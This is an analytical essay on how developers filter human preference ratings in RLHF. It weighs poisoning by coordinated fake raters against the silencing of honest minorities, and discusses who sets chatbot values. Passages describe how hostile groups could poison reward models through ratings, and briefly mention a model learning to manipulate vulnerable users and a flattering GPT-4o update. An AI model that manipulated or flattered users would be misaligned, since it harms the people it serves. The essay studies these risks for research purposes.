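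As a remedy, Karimireddy and colleagues put workers into random groups, average each group's updates, and apply the defence to the averages. With groups of two and no attackers, overall accuracy under the worst-performing defence rose from 80 to 96 per cent. But mixing also spreads the attackers. If 100 of 1,000 raters were hostile, they could end up in 100 different pairs and contaminate a fifth of the 500 averages, despite being only a tenth of the raters. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that in the worst case this method doesn't make honest contributions any more alike.

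Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the error floor disappears if a single model can suit every honest worker at once and there are few enough attackers. Honest workers then send smaller and smaller changes as training goes on, so an attacker who keeps sending large ones stands out. A large model can often suit everyone when people ask different questions, because it can learn a separate answer to each, but not when they want incompatible answers to the same question.

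The college chatbot could ask students whether they expect to need financial aid and tell only those who say yes about the grant. The company would then no longer have to choose between the 900 and the hundred. But a model that can tell users apart can learn to manipulate the vulnerable ones, as Williams and colleagues found. Nor would asking students resolve disputes about what a chatbot should tell everyone.

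### Assuming that the majority is right

Many researchers do not try to distinguish a hostile group from a minority. According to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), most preference-tuning methods still assume that all ratings come from one underlying set of preferences, and in effect treat disagreement as noise.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, are unusually open about this problem. They developed Hölder-DPO, a version of Direct Preference Optimization that nearly ignores ratings to which the model assigns a very low probability. Ordinary training responds most strongly to these ratings. Hölder-DPO multiplies a rating's usual influence by $p^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the rater's preference and $\gamma$ is a setting, normally 2.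 A preference with a probability of 90 per cent keeps 81 per cent of its usual influence, while one with a probability of 10 per cent keeps 1 per cent. After training, the method estimates what share of the ratings were wrong and lists the ones most likely to be wrong.

The mathematics works only if fewer than half the ratings are wrong. In an appendix, Fujisawa and colleagues explain that they treat the majority opinion as the true target, and minority opinions that depart from it as "noise to be filtered out". They consider this reasonable for removing toxic language or teaching a model to follow instructions, where most people tend to share a standard. They call it inappropriate and potentially harmful when a chatbot helps people form opinions or deliberate together, and for those uses they recommend methods that protect underrepresented groups.

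That distinction is sensible but hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because the same person may ask it to fix a spreadsheet and how to care for an elderly parent in one afternoon. People also disagree about what is toxic, including whether a word is a slur or a joke.

The experiments don't show whether the method can distinguish errors from dissent. Fujisawa and colleagues randomly reversed between 10 and 40 per cent of the labels in preference data. Hölder-DPO learned from the altered data better than the alternatives did, and on one dialogue dataset it identified the reversed labels almost perfectly. But random reversals have no pattern, whereas poor applicants would consistently want to hear about the grant.

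Fujisawa and colleagues also applied the method to a well-known Anthropic dataset without reversing any ratings. It classed about 25 per cent of the ratings as wrong, and removing them improved every training method they tried, as judged by GPT-4. This shows that the trained models came closer to giving the answers GPT-4 rates highly, but it doesn't establish that the removed ratings were mistakes. In many of the removed examples the researchers read, the chatbot should have refused but both answers gave the information. Raters might honestly disagree about which of two bad answers is worse.

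The estimated share of wrong ratings also depends on $\gamma$. In a test on film reviews with 40 per cent of the labels reversed, the estimate was 24 per cent with $\gamma$ at 2 and 44 per cent with $\gamma$ at 8. At the higher setting, about a fifth of the flagged labels were correct.

### The alignment trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious claim about the conflict between including minorities and resisting attacks. In *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment*, they argue that no system trained with RLHF can simultaneously be representative of diverse human values, robust against attacks and changed conditions, and feasible to compute, a limit they call the alignment trilemma. In their opening example, raters in San Francisco find a direct answer helpful, while raters in Tokyo find it harmful because it is impolite. The developer adds safeguards against the resulting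 inconsistency, and these pull the model back towards the majority.

The story is plausible, but the definitions don't capture it. Sahoo and colleagues let $V_h(\pi)$ be the value that person $h$ places on a chatbot's behaviour $\pi$, and let $\hat V(\pi)$ be the estimate from the reward model. They call the behaviour $\varepsilon$-representative if

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_h[V_h(\pi)]-\hat V(\pi)\right|\le\varepsilon.$$

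This measures whether the developer has estimated the population's average correctly, not whether the chatbot serves anybody well. Suppose the college chatbot leaves out the grant, and its reward model correctly estimates the average value of the omission as −0.11. The error is zero, so the behaviour counts as perfectly representative, even though it badly harms the hundred applicants and its average value is negative.

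Their definition of robustness has a similar gap. It requires the average value to stay above some minimum under most disturbances. If 900 people each gain 0.3 from an attack and 100 each lose 2, the average is +0.07, and the chatbot passes if the minimum is zero. The definition also treats disturbances as random draws, so a chatbot can pass even if it fails under a few rare ones, which a real attacker would look for.

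Most of the figures Sahoo and colleagues give are assumptions. They put the representativeness error of current systems at more than 0.3 to 0.5 across cultures and the probability of a robustness failure at 0.1 to 0.2, but report no measurements to support either estimate. An error of 0.3 is also hard to interpret unless we know the scale on which people's values are measured. They say current systems use only 1,000 to 10,000 samples, yet Meta assembled a million examples for its experiment with Love reactions. They acknowledge that they have not empirically validated where current models stand, and they describe their complexity calculations as "sketches".

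The trilemma also misidentifies the obstacle, at least when hostile groups imitate minorities. If poor applicants and the aid-form firm send the same ratings, the developer lacks the information to separate them, however much computation it has. Sahoo and colleagues, by contrast, say that a developer with an enormous amount of computation could be both representative and robust.

### What could break the tie

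To distinguish the hundred applicants from one attacker, the company needs evidence that is more likely in one case than in the other. Each source of such evidence has drawbacks, often for honest users.

**Identity.** If the company checks that the hundred accounts belong to a hundred people, it rules out one person with many accounts, but not a hundred people the firm has paid. It could also ask about family income, but applicants might not want to reveal it and attackers could lie. Even truthful personal details wouldn't show which raters are hostile. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. An unusual rating from a wealthy student therefore isn't evidence of bad faith.

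A developer can learn more about people's preferences without identifying anyone if it knows which ratings came from the same person. In the table of clicks above, both groups chose to leave the grant out 48.4 per cent of the time. If the company asked everyone twice, 24.9 per cent of people in Group A would leave it out both times, compared with 26.4 per cent in Group B. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs of ratings to estimate how widely preferences vary, and then partly correct the training for that variation. This recovers some of the information about strength of feeling that is lost in anonymous clicks, but it doesn't reveal who is honest, because an attacker can be as consistent as a committed minority.

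This sacrifices some privacy, since the developer has to keep a pseudonym with each rating. The developer also has to keep the individual ratings. The public dataset HelpSteer2 originally gave only the average score from five annotators, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) urges researchers to release each annotator's judgments, as HelpSteer2 now does. Once a developer has averaged the scores and deleted the originals, nobody can check whether an annotator who disagreed with the rest was careless or saw something they missed.

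A hundred ratings that arrive within an hour look more like an attack than a hundred spread over the application season. Suppose the company initially considers an attack and honest feedback equally likely, and thinks attackers are four times as likely as honest students to produce such a burst. The probability of an attack then rises to 80 per cent, above the 55 per cent threshold for discarding the ratings. But a school counsellor might have shown the chatbot to a hundred students that afternoon, and a patient attacker can spread the ratings out.

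A filter could use account history, since accounts with years of varied use are hard to fake. But poor applicants may open an account in the autumn, ask about college for two months and never return, so their accounts would look much like new fake ones. An attacker with enough time can also build a good record with harmless ratings, as the Meta filters showed.

**Sampling.** The company can survey users at random instead of waiting for people to come forward. Suppose it has 50,000 users. If the hundred ratings came from fake accounts, a random sample of 1,000 users would include about two of those accounts. If low-income students make up a tenth of all users, the sample would include about a hundred of them. An attacker would need more than 5,500 fake accounts to look like a tenth of the users. The company has to pay for the survey, and some of the people it picks won't answer. Sampling also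 protects large minorities much better than small ones, since a group of 50 users would have on average one member in the sample.

The company could ask the hundred why they want the grant mentioned. An attacker can invent reasons, and a language model can write a hundred versions of them in minutes, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence of who wrote it. But the company can check some reasons without knowing whether they came from an applicant or the aid-form firm, such as the claim that students who haven't heard of the grant rule out colleges they could afford. If that claim is true, the chatbot should probably mention the grant even if all hundred accounts are fake. Someone at the company then has to read the reasons and judge which are good, and the number of people who gave them matters much less.

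## Whose ratings are lost when raters are filtered?

A filter can mistake honest people for attackers, but few researchers have recorded whom a filter removes. One of the closest studies, *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), found that removing inconsistent annotators changed many verdicts about harm. It also found that those annotators did not come mainly from any particular group, which is somewhat reassuring for developers.

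Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 to 100. Many of the requests were borderline, such as how to reverse-engineer an app to find its security flaws. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or harm to children, and scored each person on each theme:

$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the person's ratings}}$$

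A score near 1 means the person's ratings varied as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. The more consistent half of annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half.

Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels of five annotators, who judged a request harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests, but their appendix gives smaller counts. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the consistent half reversed 17 of 150 verdicts (11 per cent) and panels from the inconsistent half reversed 11. Together these make nearly 19 per cent, so the published figure may combine them. Even 11 per cent is large enough to matter, and since consistent annotators were stricter, a chatbot trained only on their ratings would probably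 refuse more borderline requests.

Race, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion and sexual orientation barely predicted who was inconsistent. This counts against the claim that every quality filter silences a group. But the analysis included only 97 people, so the estimates are imprecise. Black annotators scored 0.03 higher than the comparison group, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.08. That margin is nearly as large as the standard deviation between annotators after allowing for their traits, which was about 0.09, so the study can't exclude a difference big enough to matter.

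The score may also penalise careful people. Someone who rates every request about children at 90 looks perfectly consistent on that theme, while someone who reads each request more closely, and gives a parent's innocent question 10 and a dangerous request 95, looks much less consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

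Some ratings seem to express nobody's opinion, and a developer can discard those without silencing anyone. In the PRISM data, one participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had given identical replies ratings at least 15 points apart, and judged that 25 reflected no real preference.

### Honest dissenters and lazy spammers

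Filters that look for disagreement are more worrying than those that look for inconsistency. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested whether such filters remove spammers, who click through a task without doing it properly, or honest people with unusual opinions. They needed datasets in which spammers had already been identified from several kinds of evidence, such as attention checks, and only two of the 22 they considered were suitable. In one, 123 people, including 19 known spammers, had rated 350 items for an AI safety dataset. In the other, 207 crowdworkers, including 40 spammers, had answered 16 questions about their working lives.

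Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters by three common measures of reliability and removed those with the lowest scores. On the survey of crowdworkers, no filter at any setting classified people more accurately than removing nobody, so at least half of the people each filter removed were honest. On the safety data, two of the three filters did better than removing nobody, but only while they removed fewer than 10 per cent of raters. On both datasets, once a filter had removed more than about 5 per cent of raters, the average ratings drifted away from those of the honest raters.

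The filters failed because they were based on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most of the real spammers answered much like everyone else, and the ones who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Suppose the majority calls 70 of 100 chatbot answers safe. A spammer who always clicks "safe" agrees with the majority 70 times. An honest rater with stricter standards might accept only 30 of those 70 answers and reject the same 30 that the majority rejects. That makes 60 agreements, so a filter based on agreement would remove the honest rater before the spammer.

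This is direct evidence that common filters discard honest opinions, though Fleisig and colleagues did not examine which social groups held those opinions. They recommend removing very few people based on their ratings alone, and also using other evidence, such as time spent on the task or questions with known answers. By that standard, Ghafouri and colleagues made an extreme comparison, since they set aside half the annotators.

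### Counting the people removed

In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) counted the raters of each political affiliation that a filter removed. The raters had judged how offensive or toxic online comments were. The filter removed everyone who scored below 0.1 on CrowdTruth, one of the three measures Fleisig and colleagues tested. CrowdTruth gives higher scores to raters who agree with others.

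| Raters removed | Comments on US cable news videos | Comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 8 | 3 |
| Republicans | 9 | 12 |
| Independents | 8 | 2 |

The filter removed raters about equally from all three groups in the first dataset, but removed mostly Republicans in the second. The second result is more surprising if Republicans were a smaller share of the raters. If they made up a third, removing 17 people at random would remove 12 or more Republicans only about once in 500 tries, compared with about once in 14 if they made up half.

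The filter also made Republicans in the second dataset appear to agree with one another more. Their agreement rose from 0.19 to 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while Democrats' barely changed, from 0.28 to 0.29. Someone who saw only the filtered data would think that Republicans agreed with one another as much as Democrats did. The counts don't show whether the 12 Republicans were careless or held unusual views.

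Sometimes a group loses more of its ratings because its members make more mistakes. In *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020), crowdworkers judged the truth of statements about the pandemic, and those who described themselves as very conservative were slightly less accurate. A filter based on gold labels would remove more of these workers, and a developer can defend that result when the question is factual.

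Attention checks look fairer because they don't consider a person's opinions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected people's preferences between AI answers and asked annotators to explain 28 per cent of their choices. It removed more than 350 annotators who repeatedly failed these and other checks. This approach lets someone with an unusual preference stay if they can give a reason for it.

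But attention checks can remove more people from some groups than others, as two studies unrelated to AI found. In *Negative interpretation bias and emotional responses to positive contexts*, psychologists excluded 65 of 203 students, 50 of them for failing at least one of five attention checks. The excluded students were more likely to be Black or Middle Eastern than the rest, although the numbers were small, with only six Black students in the final sample. *Understanding, Trusting, and Applying Scientific Insights to Improve Your Health* describes a larger American survey that removed 218 people for failing at least two of three checks. They didn't differ significantly from the others in gender or education, but they were younger and had slightly lower incomes. People who fail may have been paying less attention, but removing them still leaves a sample that is older and slightly richer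 than the full group who took part.

No published study appears to have measured whose ratings a filter removes from a live chatbot's feedback. Xu and colleagues filtered real ratings from BlenderBot 3's users, but they tested how this affected the accuracy of reward models. To find out whose ratings were removed, a developer would need to know its users' backgrounds, which chatbots don't usually ask about. It could survey a random sample of users and link their answers to their ratings under a pseudonym. Until a developer does this, we can only infer who loses influence over a live chatbot from data on annotators and other systems.

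### Why raters disagree

One reason to expect losses is that most disagreement between annotators isn't caused by carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several annotators had compared the same pairs of answers. The annotators clearly disagreed about which answer was better in 39 per cent of pairs in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other.

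Zhang and colleagues read samples of these disagreements and identified the likely causes, often more than one for the same pair. The most common was length, with some people wanting more detail than others in 38 per cent of the cases from one dataset and 44 per cent from the other. About a fifth of the disagreements arose because the request was unclear and each answer interpreted it differently. Annotators can also miss mistakes in the answers or disagree about how serious they are, and such mistakes played a part in 14 per cent of cases in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other.

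A developer that treats disagreement between raters as error will therefore usually be wrong about its cause. The original public release of HelpSteer2, one of the two datasets, left out the examples with the most disagreement, so a model trained on it would have learned nothing from them. These findings show that filters can discard real preferences, but not that any particular community loses, because people who like short answers aren't a social minority in the usual sense.

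A filter can wrongly classify a whole community as bad raters when its members judge things differently from others. Simulations in *NUTMEG* (2025) show that standard methods of scoring raters can make good annotators look unreliable when they systematically disagree with others. How often this happens depends on how strongly people's backgrounds shape their ratings, which varies with the task. In the PluriHarms data, people with more experience of online abuse rated requests as more harmful, but all the measured traits together explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings. Race had no significant effect by itself.

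Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, found larger differences. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers, mostly on gender-related subjects. Men rated the answers 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than white participants did.

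Ali and colleagues also tested what a model loses when training leaves out disagreement. They trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, combining them in five ways, and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the models' answers.

| Ratings used in training | Average change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
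| One person's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Part of the difference must come from the amount of data, though, because raters disagreed on 85 per cent of the answers, so requiring full agreement left very little to train on. Comparing averaging with using one person's rating is more informative, because both give the model one label per answer. Averaging produced a reduction in toxicity that was over 50 per cent larger. Unlike a majority vote, an average changes when a minority objects. But averaging several ratings also cancels out some random error, so the result doesn't prove that minority opinions caused the improvement.

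High agreement between raters also doesn't show that they speak for the public. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) retells the story of UCLA researchers who classified television programmes by how violent they were. They focused so much on agreement between raters that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

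### From a dialect to a low trust score

Classifiers that detect abusive language give a more specific reason to worry about minority raters. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on automated moderation, describes two studies from 2019. Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a classifier on each of five sets of tweets, and all five predicted abuse substantially more often in African American English than in standard American English.

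Some of the bias came from the people who labelled the tweets. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect it was probably written in. In a 2022 study, Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. If most annotators misread a harmless tweet, a filter based on agreement will count the disagreement against anyone who understood it.

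The problem also occurs in reward models, which are part of preference tuning itself, and not only in old Twitter classifiers. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports cases in which reward models reversed their ranking of two answers after researchers rewrote the text in African American English. One of the rewritten sentences was a refusal to promote discriminatory ideas. These examples don't show how often such failures happen.

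A developer that used such a classifier to decide which users to trust would turn errors about sentences into errors about people. Suppose a developer ignores ratings from anyone whose conversation Xu and colleagues would have called adversarial, with more than 5 per cent of its messages flagged, and each user sends 20 harmless messages. Two wrongly flagged messages are then enough to exclude someone. If the classifier wrongly flags each message with probability $e$, independently of the others, the chance of exclusion is

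$$1-(1-e)^{20}-20e(1-e)^{19}.$$

If $e$ is 2 per cent for speakers of standard English, about 6 per cent of them lose their ratings. If $e$ is 4 per cent for speakers of African American English, about 19 per cent of them do. Here, doubling the error rate for messages roughly triples the share of honest people excluded. People who write to the chatbot every day give the classifier more chances to make mistakes, so a rule that excluded people after a fixed number of flags would wrongly exclude frequent users most often.

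The developer would also lose the ratings most likely to reveal the fault. If a chatbot misunderstands African American English or lectures its speakers about their language, those speakers are the most likely to press thumbs-down. The classifier would then give their ratings less weight because of the same kind of misunderstanding. This is an inference from how the filters work, but a developer could test it by writing the same harmless messages in several dialects and comparing their trust scores.

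### How an open channel can silence people

An unfiltered channel doesn't guarantee that minorities will be heard, because hostile groups can use it against them. In 2014, Facebook suspended the accounts of many drag performers for breaking its real-name rule. Chris Cox, then the company's chief product officer, apologised and said that one person had reported several hundred of the accounts as fake. In December 2021, Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam that had targeted activists and other critics of the government. Its members had submitted hundreds of false complaints against some targets and thousands against others to try to get them removed from the platform.

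The tactic used in complaints against accounts could also work on ratings, although a thumbs-down only affects how a chatbot answers and doesn't directly threaten a person. Suppose 40 Vietnamese dissidents press thumbs-up on an accurate answer about the arrest of a blogger, and a network of government supporters presses thumbs-down 1,000 times. If every rating counted equally, a reward model would estimate the answer's approval at 4 per cent. The dissidents' ratings would still be in the data but would have almost no effect.

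Filtering by agreement would make matters worse here, because the 40 honest raters are the ones who disagree with the majority. A filter that detects signs of coordination could remove the network's ratings and keep the dissidents' ratings, provided the dissidents hadn't organised a campaign of their own.

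## Does filtering put the developer's judgment in place of the users'?

To filter ratings, a developer has to decide what a good rating looks like, and its own opinions affect that decision. Gold labels are the clearest case, because someone at the company writes the correct answers. Suppose the man who believes that children owe their parents care at home applies to work as an annotator. He agrees with the company's gold labels on 95 per cent of practical questions, such as how to fix a spreadsheet, but on only 20 per cent of questions about family duty. If family duty makes up a share $k$ of the test, his overall agreement is

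$$0.95(1-k)+0.20k=0.95-0.75k.$$

With a pass mark of 75 per cent, he gets the job only if family duty makes up less than about 27 per cent of the test. So the company's choice of questions matters as well as its choice of answers.

Users don't take such tests, but annotators' opinions can still affect how a developer treats users' ratings. Meta, for example, used crowdworkers' answers to judge its filter for BlenderBot 3.

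Instructions to annotators also carry the developer's views into the model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They told annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When they asked the model what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. They suspect their instruction was partly responsible.

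A developer also decides what counts as offensive or abusive. OpenAI's researchers classed a text as sensitive if it could provoke strong negative feelings, for example by being political or judgemental. They favoured annotators who flagged the same texts as they did. Meta's researchers had to choose a threshold for calling a BlenderBot 3 conversation adversarial. People who judge differently can then look like poor annotators or abusive users.

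### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their annotators very differently, and published detailed accounts of them a month apart. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT after a screening test. Its researchers measured how often each candidate agreed with them when ranking answers to the same prompt and when identifying sensitive content. They also scored candidates' own answers to delicate prompts, and asked which topics or cultural groups the candidates felt able to identify sensitive speech about. The soft cutoffs were 75 per cent agreement on both rankings and sensitive content, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers.

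That is a demanding standard. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, researchers agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. If the screening questions were as hard as those comparisons, a typical researcher might have failed a test written by a colleague. The screening questions may have been clearer, though.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", as well as to the annotators' preferences. Customers also had influence, because most of the training prompts came from them. Most of these customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI's employees, which skewed the group towards the company's own contacts. Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences.

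They also hired annotators from the same firms without screening them. This second group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened group did, and agreed with one another slightly more often (77 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent for the screened group). So screening didn't produce annotators with obviously unusual tastes. But annotators preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, and the difference in quality was so large that people who disagree about family duty could easily agree on which model was better. Many such disagreements wouldn't have shown up in the training data, since most comparisons were judged by just one contractor each.

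In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They did not filter workers by agreement, hoping that ratings from a varied crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. When they later compared choices, the workers agreed with them only about 63 per cent of the time. At that rate, the average worker would have fallen below OpenAI's cutoff, although the two companies used different questions.

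Anthropic still selected its workers in several ways. It invited only workers based in the United States, after spot checks suggested that data from a wider pool was worse. It then looked at about 20 people who had produced roughly 80 per cent of the data, and kept those whose conversations were the most sophisticated and varied. It also banned a few workers for very poor data. Judging people by their writing probably favours those who are educated and write fluent English, even though it doesn't test whether they share the company's opinions.

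Bai and colleagues did not remove crowdworkers who disagreed with them, yet on about 320 comparisons their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. One likely reason is that training on many people's choices cancels out some of their individual mistakes. If so, even a developer that only wants to reproduce its own judgment may gain less than it expects from removing people who disagree. However, the researchers suspected that this sample was unrepresentative, so the result is only suggestive.

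### What companies say about newer models

Most of what outsiders know about annotators at the large companies comes from these early papers. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined public documents on six families of models from five companies. He graded how fully they answered ten questions, including who chose the model's objectives, how the company selected annotators and whether it filtered their preferences. Only early documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta contained high-quality information. He found nothing about filtering preference data for Google's Gemini and Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, and nothing further on how OpenAI selected annotators for GPT-4 and later models.

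Secrecy may be one reason, but Chalkidis thinks others matter more: companies now write mainly about new capabilities, may have changed little in how they collect human preferences, and increasingly use models to produce the training data. When a model does the rating, the developer's judgment enters through the written principles it gives that model.

Documents from 2026 add little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has one paragraph on crowdworkers. It confirms that they select preferred answers and covers their pay and working conditions, but not how they are screened or how their choices are combined. In an August 2026 document on two GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI lists information from users, human trainers and researchers among its training data and mentions "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality", but doesn't explain how it judges the quality of a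 rating.

This fits a wider decline in transparency. According to Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025), AI companies scored an average of 40 out of 100 on a transparency index, significantly lower than the year before. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that major companies want to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

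Researchers still use gold labels. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 16 annotators who compared long research reports written by AI. Each had to agree with at least 80 per cent of the gold labels and then pass an interview with the lead annotator. The stated aim was to make annotators interpret the criteria in the same way, not to impose a single taste, and the instructions deliberately set no fixed weights for the criteria. But if some test questions require a choice between a thorough report and a clear one, candidates have to share the examiner's priorities to match the gold labels.

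### What each role requires

Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can fill, and whether any of this screening is objectionable depends on which role they fill. He recommends a different procedure for each, and separates evidence about facts from evidence about a community's views.

| Role | Whom to choose | A suitable question | How to check answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
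| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to answer as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Gold labels or agreement between raters | A majority verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between raters | A majority verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Keep the share on each side |
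| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the chatbot be able to give this answer? | Neither gold labels nor agreement | Whatever is fair, perhaps majority rule |

Suppose a developer asks 100 randomly chosen people whether its chatbot should raise a father's wishes before it discusses care homes. Sixty say yes and 40 say no. The designers would say no, so they remove the 60 yes answers, which leaves a unanimous no.

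If the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgment, the filter has worked, because without it the majority would have said yes, which the designers didn't want. If the developer wanted to know what the community thinks, the filter has changed the estimated support from 60 per cent to zero. If the raters were supposed to have authority over the developer, the filter has defeated the purpose of asking them. That authority depended on their representing the public, and the remaining 40 represent only people who already agreed with the designers.

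Removing dissenters can be a mistake even when the goal is to match the designers' own judgment. A rater who keeps disagreeing with the gold labels may have found an unclear instruction, and OpenAI amended its instructions when they proved confusing or inconsistent. The designers may also want the chatbot to follow the community's view of what is offensive even when they don't share it, which Coyne calls a nested preference. In that case, a rater who copies the designers' personal opinions isn't doing what the designers want.

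Coyne classifies OpenAI's InstructGPT as extending the designers' judgment and Anthropic's 2022 work as gathering evidence, since Anthropic selected people who seemed thoughtful and then mostly let them judge. He criticises OpenAI for also asking would-be annotators which groups they could recognise sensitive speech about, because that treats annotators as independent sources of knowledge. This criticism seems too harsh. OpenAI wanted annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and said it could not legally hire by demographic traits. That looks like a nested preference, in which the designers try to take account of views other than their own.

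Coyne is more persuasive about the instructions. Annotators who read only that an answer should be "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, their own opinion or the community's standards. In the guidelines for InstructGPT's final evaluations, OpenAI defined each word at length, but for borderline cases it told annotators to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. It had hired annotators partly because they agreed with its researchers, but this instruction asked for their own preferences. Coyne calls the likely result fragmentation, a dataset in which different raters have answered different questions.

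Giving raters authority doesn't entirely remove the developer's judgment either. Coyne says a judgment about harm must still reflect a reasonable view of what harm is, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable. A developer could abuse that power by calling every inconvenient vote unreasonable.

### Responsibility laundering

Suppose the developer in the care-home example announces that a panel of the public chose the chatbot's advice, without mentioning that it removed 60 of the 100 members for disagreeing. When a family complains, the developer says it was respecting the panel's decision. Coyne suggests calling this "responsibility laundering", adapting the term "agency laundering" from the philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham. A company presents its raters as independent experts or representatives while keeping much of the control, so some of the blame for harmful answers appears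 to move to the raters.

The charge holds only if a developer publicly claims independence and its process contradicts that claim. It doesn't fit InstructGPT, because OpenAI said openly that the model reflected its researchers' preferences. It also doesn't fit OpenAI's conduct after the flattering GPT-4o update, because the company accepted that launching it was its own mistake and didn't blame the users who had liked the model.

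Chalkidis gives some reason to worry about the industry more generally. In about half of the projects he examined, no document stated who had decided that the objectives were appropriate. In many of them, he also saw an effort to shift some of the authority to annotators because they make the final choices, even though the company's guidelines and training heavily influence those choices. His reading of the documents doesn't establish that anyone intended to avoid blame.

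Outsiders can't currently check the charge that filtering users' ratings replaces the users' judgment with the developer's, because they don't know what companies remove. A developer could answer the charge by publishing how many ratings its filters deleted, why, and how the deletions changed the totals on disputed questions. Outsiders could then see the 60 deleted votes.

### The case for letting the developer decide

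Someone has to choose between incompatible preferences. Ouyang and colleagues point out that no single system can satisfy everyone at once or make trade-offs that everyone would endorse. If the developer doesn't choose, the choice often falls to the users who happened to leave ratings, and they don't represent the public either.

Accountability is the best reason to leave the choice with the developer. Coyne notes that when raters extend the designers' judgment, the designers keep full responsibility for the result, whereas giving raters independence spreads that responsibility more widely. People harmed by bad advice can complain to a company, sue it or ask a regulator to act, but they can do very little about the ratings of many anonymous users.

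A developer can also write its judgment down. Anthropic said in its 2026 system card that it trained its models towards the values in a published constitution, a document setting out how they should behave. Anyone can read and dispute a published rule, which isn't possible with the unstated reasons behind a million clicks. But publishing the rules doesn't settle how a company applies them. A principle such as "respect the user's family" would leave the care-home question open, and outsiders still couldn't see which ratings the company had discarded for conflicting with it.

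Leaving raters to their own standards can also produce careless judgments. In 2022, Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", yet they often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) notes that researchers often leave the criteria vague on purpose, especially when the raters are experts, and expect the reward model to learn what matters. But even experts can judge citations lazily, so the paper suggests giving raters clear rubrics or tools that help them understand the cited text. A developer that tells raters to check whether a source exists is imposing a standard, but one that most users would probably welcome.

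The law requires developers to make some of these judgments. Anthropic's framework for complying with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers how the company assesses and limits systemic risks. If Anthropic failed to assess and limit those risks, it couldn't excuse the failure by showing that users had given dangerous answers a thumbs-up. But duties about large-scale risks don't give a company special authority over how a daughter should weigh her career against her father's wishes.

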